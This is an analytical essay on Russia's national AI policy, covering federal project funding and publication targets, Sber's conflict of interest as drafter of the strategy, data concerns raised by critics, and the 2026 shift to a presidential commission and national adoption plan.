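The federal project began in 2021. The largest planned recipient was a state fund that was to pass on 7.1 billion in grants to small innovative companies. Chip and hardware developers were due 6 billion, the research centres 5.7 billion and the Skolkovo Foundation 5.3 billion. Skolkovo's money was for organisations that tried out AI products, which had to add almost as much of their own. Smaller sums went to government-backed non-profit bodies: University 20.35 for courses and student projects, Russia – Country of Opportunities for hackathons, and National Priorities for a campaign to increase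 public trust in AI. The government's Analytical Center was to receive 0.9 billion to monitor the project.

In its *Artificial Intelligence Almanac* (2021), the NTI Competence Center for Artificial Intelligence at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology judged that Russian AI was lagging behind other countries and recommended three to five times as much research funding.

Even so, Russia exceeded the project's targets for publications. The Russian Ministry of Science and Higher Education's *In 2024, Publications on Artificial Intelligence Exceeded the Control Values* reports that Russian researchers had 111 papers at top-ranked AI conferences and 165 articles in leading journals in 2024, against a target of 90 for each. The ministry also reported that they had 77 or 137 such journal articles in 2023, depending on the database, against a target of 60.

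The rise in conference papers, from 33 in 2019, is impressive, but the federal project accounts for only part of it. The passport allocated no money to the national publication targets and required the science ministry to meet them through its existing programmes. The subsidised research centres were supposed to produce 36 of the 90 conference papers. The ministry was also reporting on targets that it was responsible for meeting.

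A third target, for Russia's h-index in AI, was too easy. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* Russian AI papers have at least *h* citations each. The target for 2023 was 53, and the actual value was 76 in one database and 84 in another. The index includes papers from earlier years and usually grows slowly, so Russia was probably well above the target before the research centres had published much.

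Publications also reveal little about whether the project achieved its stated purpose, which was for businesses and citizens to use products based mainly on Russian AI. The evidence on this is more about activity than effect. For example, Russia's presidential academy of public administration measured how far federal agencies were using AI in its *AI Maturity Index of Federal Executive Bodies* (2024), as the passport had required. In slides from 2026, the economy ministry's SAPFIR project office counted 13 leading AI research centres, more than twice the six in the passport, though the project may have contributed little to some of them.

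The federal project ended in 2024 with the Digital Economy programme. A new national project, Data Economy, replaced the programme in 2025 and has its own federal project called "Artificial Intelligence". In May 2025 the government approved an AI Development Centre to coordinate the use of AI in the economy and public administration, according to www1.ru's *Artificial intelligence will appear in the Russian government* (2025). Its planned work included supporting developers, expanding computing power and collecting examples of good practice from different industries.

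## Should a state bank write national AI policy, and does Sber still do so?

Sber had a conflict of interest when it drafted Russia's AI policy, though the approved federal project did not earmark public money for it by name. By 2026 the government's own bodies were preparing the main new document, a national plan for AI adoption. Sber kept much of its influence through its access to officials, one of whom it recruited that November.

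### Whose investment was it?

The conflict is clearest in the February 2020 plan, which put the cost of developing AI at 244 billion roubles. Sber offered 112 billion, about 46% of the total and 74% of the funding from outside the federal budget. Petrella and colleagues itemise nearly all of Sber's share.

| Purpose | Billion roubles | Share of Sber's 112 bn |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Sber's own business | almost 55 | 49% |
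| Design and development of AI software | 34 | 30% |
| Scientific research | 13 | 12% |
| Better data for machine learning | 4.5 | 4% |
| Not itemised | about 5.5 | 5% |

In Sber's defence, it was paying for nearly half of the plan with its own money, which gave it a better claim to help write the plan than a company hoping to rely on subsidies. The public carried some of the risk because the state owned half of Sber, but the bank's private shareholders also carried some.

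Much of the money, however, may not have been a contribution. Petrella and colleagues think Sber would probably have made these investments "regardless", and the bank's later spending supports this view. Sber put about 30 billion roubles into AI in 2020, and at that rate it would have spent the 112 billion in under four years without any national plan. The 34 billion for software may also have been ordinary product development, since Sber was about to start selling AI products to consumers.

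Counting Sber's internal projects made the plan look less dependent on the state than it was. The federal budget was to provide 37% of the 244 billion, but without those projects the total falls to about 189 billion and the federal share rises to 48%. Both the government and Sber had a reason not to ask how much of the spending was new, because the government could announce a large national investment while paying for only part of it, and Sber could play the "good corporate citizen", in the words of Petrella and colleagues.

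Most of the federal project's money was meant for others, so it would be wrong to conclude that Sber wrote itself a subsidy. Sber stood to gain more from the rest of the policy, including looser rules on data, a preference for Russian technology, and a larger supply of specialists and start-ups to draw on.

The checks on this conflict of interest were weak. Gref co-chaired the subcommittee that oversaw the state's agreement with his own company. The government had become Sber's controlling shareholder four months before it approved the federal project in August 2020, so it had a financial interest in the bank's success. An independent review of the drafts would have addressed much of the criticism, but most of the officials who reviewed them came from ministries with their own claims on the budget.

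### Would a private company have been a better choice?

Petrella and colleagues argue that state companies are, with a few exceptions, less productive than private ones and face too little competition to push them to innovate. They also consider the state sector at least as exposed to politics as the private sector. Their example is Alexander Povalko, who ran the state-backed Russian Venture Company until his arrest in 2020 for alleged fraud and misspending.

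Sber may be one of the exceptions on productivity, because Gref had modernised it so much. It had trained more than 35,000 employees in AI skills at its own Data Academy. But the argument about competition applies even if Sber is well run. State companies that invest successfully in AI become more dominant and harder for newcomers to displace. In the United States and China, by contrast, private companies did most of the work of applying AI, even where the government guided them.

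The usual reply is that Russia had few private companies that could have taken the lead. Growth had been low for a decade, venture capital was scarce, and political interests had captured the courts. The head of Baring Vostok, one of the country's largest private equity firms, was under house arrest on a charge that Petrella and colleagues call politically motivated. They regard money from state firms as crucial for AI start-ups in these conditions. For example, Sber ran a programme with the American venture fund 500 Startups and chose seven of more than 800 entries for further investment. One was Third Opinion, which uses AI to analyse medical images.

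This is a good argument for letting Sber invest but a poor one for letting it write policy, because a bank can finance start-ups without drafting the rules they work under. It also excuses the state for a problem it helped create. Courts that private investors could trust would have done more for competition than giving the largest bank another role.

Yandex was the obvious private alternative, and its AI products were stronger than Sber's in several fields. By the time the policy was complete, the two companies were direct competitors. They had dissolved their joint ventures after disagreements, and Sber had taken Mail.ru Group as a partner instead. On 22 September 2020, Yandex announced plans to buy Tinkoff, a large private bank, though the deal collapsed within a month. On 24 September, when the federal project was less than a month old, Sber launched Salyut, a family of three voice assistants,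 in a market that Yandex's Alice dominated.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply, correctly, that Yandex contributed to the strategy, joined the AI Alliance and never applied to draft a roadmap. But the lack of an application is weaker evidence than it looks, because the work on AI may already have seemed promised to Sber. A contributor also has less control than the company that writes the final draft, especially when the two compete.

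However, there is little sign that Sber used the draft against Yandex. The signed strategy's preference for domestic technology helped both companies, and its principle of competition didn't give either an advantage over the other. Yandex mainly lost influence over the state's priorities, and it is hard to say how it would have used that influence.

### Data for the bank and for the Kremlin

The harshest criticism from a Russian commentator concerned data. In *How the Kremlin Set Its Sights on Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion article for Carnegie that The Moscow Times republished, Konstantin Gaaze (2019) attacked Sber's planned AI experiment with the Moscow city government. He alleged that the bank wanted data so it could earn more from its clients in a stagnant economy, while the Kremlin's political managers wanted it to learn more about voters.

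Gaaze took his facts from a Kommersant report of 13 August 2019. The platform was to hold anonymised records of payments, parking tickets, fines and health screenings, along with data from federal and regional information systems. A council would oversee the experiments. Its members were to include Gref, Moscow's mayor Sergei Sobyanin, Deputy Prime Minister Akimov and two Kremlin officials, Andrei Belousov and Sergei Kiriyenko. Kiriyenko, the president's first deputy chief of staff, ran domestic politics.

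Gaaze predicted from this that Gref would become the country's "AI national commercial director", while Kiriyenko would build a system for targeting political messages in time for the 2024 presidential election. He wrote that Kiriyenko had tried such targeting in the 2018 campaign, and that Kremlin officials had found the results too crude because there was too little data.

Kiriyenko's seat on the council is the best support for the allegation. The council was supposed to supervise experiments in city government, and it is not obvious why that needed the Kremlin's chief political operative. But his seat is weak evidence of what he planned to do with the data. Gaaze relies on unnamed officials for his account of the 2018 campaign, and he assumes that the methods of Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy he used as a comparison, had worked. Anonymised records would also have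 been of limited use for sending messages to particular voters, unless someone could reverse the anonymisation.

Gaaze's other complaint, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, was that the authorities had not discussed with the public who would take part in the experiments and on what terms. He asked whether a commercial operator could collect data from government services, on what legal basis, and whether it should have to publish what it learned. These were reasonable questions to ask a company that was also drafting the national strategy, since the strategy called for wider access to public data.

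### How far could ministries check Sber?

The best defence of the arrangement is that Sber only wrote drafts, which ministries could cut or refuse to approve, as they did with the federal project. Sber's proposal for that project was cut by 60 billion roubles, which would not have happened if the company had captured the government.

This shows that Sber could not dictate the budget, but it is weaker evidence that other agencies limited Sber's influence over the content, because their known disputes were mostly about money rather than what Russia should do with AI. Sber also wrote the first draft three times, which let it decide what the other agencies would argue about.

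The cuts may even have increased Sber's influence. Petrella and colleagues observe that shrinking budgets made officials rely more on companies to drive investment in AI. Sber's spending did not depend on the federal project, so the bank's part grew as the state contributed less.

### The government takes over the drafting

Putin revised the National Strategy in February 2024. It is unclear who prepared the revision, so it is little help in judging whether Sber's role had changed by then. Unlike the 2019 version, the strategy now has a numerical target. It calls for AI to add a total of at least 11.2 trillion roubles to Russia's GDP by 2030, as Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko recalled in Prime's *Chernyshenko Announces Update of Russia's AI Strategy* (2026). The usefulness of this target depends on how well the government can determine which growth came from AI.

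The change is clearer from late 2025. On 19 November Putin attended AI Journey, Sber's annual conference. As a result of the conference, he ordered the creation of a presidential AI commission, according to the Kremlin's notice on its first meeting (May 2026). On 3 January 2026 he also ordered a national plan for bringing AI into the economy, social services and public administration from 2027 to 2030.

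The commission, formed in February 2026, sets strategic approaches to AI and coordinates policy. Its first co-chairs were two officials, Maxim Oreshkin and Dmitry Grigorenko. As economy minister, Oreshkin had led the government's AI subcommittee with Gref, and he is now a deputy chief of staff to the president. Grigorenko was a deputy prime minister and head of the government's staff. Sber and Yandex have representatives on the commission, according to Kommersant's *Putin Adds Chernyshenko to AI Commission* (2026).

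This is a real change from 2019, when Gref co-chaired the body that coordinated AI policy and Yandex had no comparable position. Gref was still prominent at the commission's second meeting, on 15 July. Photographs in the President of Russia's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) show him with the ministers of finance, industry and digital development, as well as Tigran Khudaverdyan of Yandex and Tatyana Kim, head of the online marketplace Wildberries.

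The commission is not a very independent judge of the companies it includes. At its first meeting, in May, participants agreed that Sber's and Yandex's products were among the best in the world. They also discussed how to promote Russian AI abroad, which would help the same two companies.

Government bodies seem to have led the work on the national plan, which Tatyana Samusenko describes in *Grigorenko: National AI Plan Sets the Approach to Adoption* (2026), published in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. At the federal level, the plan has more than 170 indicators for projects in 16 sectors, and 32 agencies are responsible for meeting them. It also includes support for developers and a list of rules to relax, in areas ranging from data access to infrastructure construction. Working groups of a government AI subcommittee drew up the list with agencies and AI industry representatives.

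Sber may well have influenced the plan through those working groups, but nobody describes it as the author. Assigning each target to an agency also addresses one of the complaints about the 2019 policy, under which the federal project provided no money for work on AI adoption. The agencies may still lack that money.

The plan was late. In early October Grigorenko expected its adoption by the end of the month, according to Vedomosti's *National Plan for AI Adoption to Be Approved by End of Month* (2026). The article mentions about 170 measures, probably the same items that Samusenko calls indicators. On 24 November Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin described the plan as a draft prepared on the president's instructions, according to RIA Novosti's *Draft National Plan for AI Adoption Prepared* (2026). Two days later Putin was still proposing that the government approve it, as Anton Balakirev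 reported in *Putin Proposes Updating Russia's AI Strategy* (2026).

### What influence does Sber still have?

Sber now has less formal authority over AI policy than in 2019, but probably no less access to the people who make it. When Putin visited the bank's headquarters in November 2025, he received a 90-minute briefing on AI. It compared AI development around the world, covered the use of AI in public administration and assessed Russia's main developers of generative AI, Sber and Yandex, according to Interfax's *Putin receives detailed information about AI development in Russia, world* (2025). The briefing took place at Sber's offices before a tour of an exhibition of Russian technology, a setting that did not encourage criticism of Sber.

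Gref also argues publicly for Sber's preferred policy. On 17 July 2026 he addressed the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, as an invited expert. The Council's *German Gref Spoke about Global Challenges and Russia's Opportunities in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises his argument that Russia needed its own large AI models, computing infrastructure and algorithms because foreign suppliers could cut off access and the developers of open models could close them later.

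The danger is real for a country under sanctions, but Sber sells the remedy Gref proposed. His listeners do not seem to have objected. Valentina Matviyenko, the chamber's speaker, called him the "main driver" of AI in Russia and credited Sber with the country's greatest achievements in the field. She and Gref also toured an exhibition by the bank.

Putin praised Sber just as warmly on 26 November 2026, after that year's AI Journey. Prime's *Putin Thanks Sber and Gref for Developing AI in Russia* (2026) quotes him thanking the bank for taking up AI "without any instructions" and then drawing in ministries and agencies.

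Putin's remark is only partly right as history. Sber did invest in AI before anyone asked it to, but its work on the strategy followed a presidential instruction that named it. The remark gives only weak support to the idea that Sber pushed for a national policy rather than just accepting the job, since Putin was thanking his host nearly eight years later, at a meeting with young prizewinners.

The most concrete sign of Sber's continuing influence is Grigorenko's new job. He left the government in October 2026, while the national plan was still waiting for approval. Kommersant reported on 11 November that Gref had proposed him as a deputy chairman of Sber's management board and that the supervisory board had approved him, subject to clearance from the central bank. According to Lyubov Kapustina's *Former Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko Nominated for Sber Post* (2026), he was to manage the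 group's relations with the federal and regional authorities, including on digitalisation and the use of AI in the public sector.

Sber recruited Grigorenko, who had co-chaired the AI commission and presented the national plan, to deal with the agencies that would carry it out. His hiring gives Sber detailed knowledge of the plan and the people behind it, which smaller AI companies will find hard to match. It doesn't mean that he favoured the bank while in office, and such moves are common in other countries. Putin removed Grigorenko from the commission on 26 November and made Chernyshenko co-chair in his place, so the position at least stayed with the government.

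The state therefore now drafts the policy, and Sber has gone from writing it to being a favoured insider. This is better for competition, because Yandex and other companies now have a place in the discussion and officials are answerable for the targets. But Sber's influence has become harder to trace. In 2019 anyone could at least roughly compare the bank's proposals with the text that Putin signed. A suggestion that Sber makes in a working group, or that a former deputy prime minister makes to his old colleagues, leaves much less evidence.

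The next case will be the update to the National Strategy that Putin proposed at the 2026 conference. It would have a horizon of 2036 and prepare management, industry and social services for people and autonomous systems to work together. Chernyshenko confirmed the next day, from the same stage at Sber's headquarters, that "we" would update the strategy.
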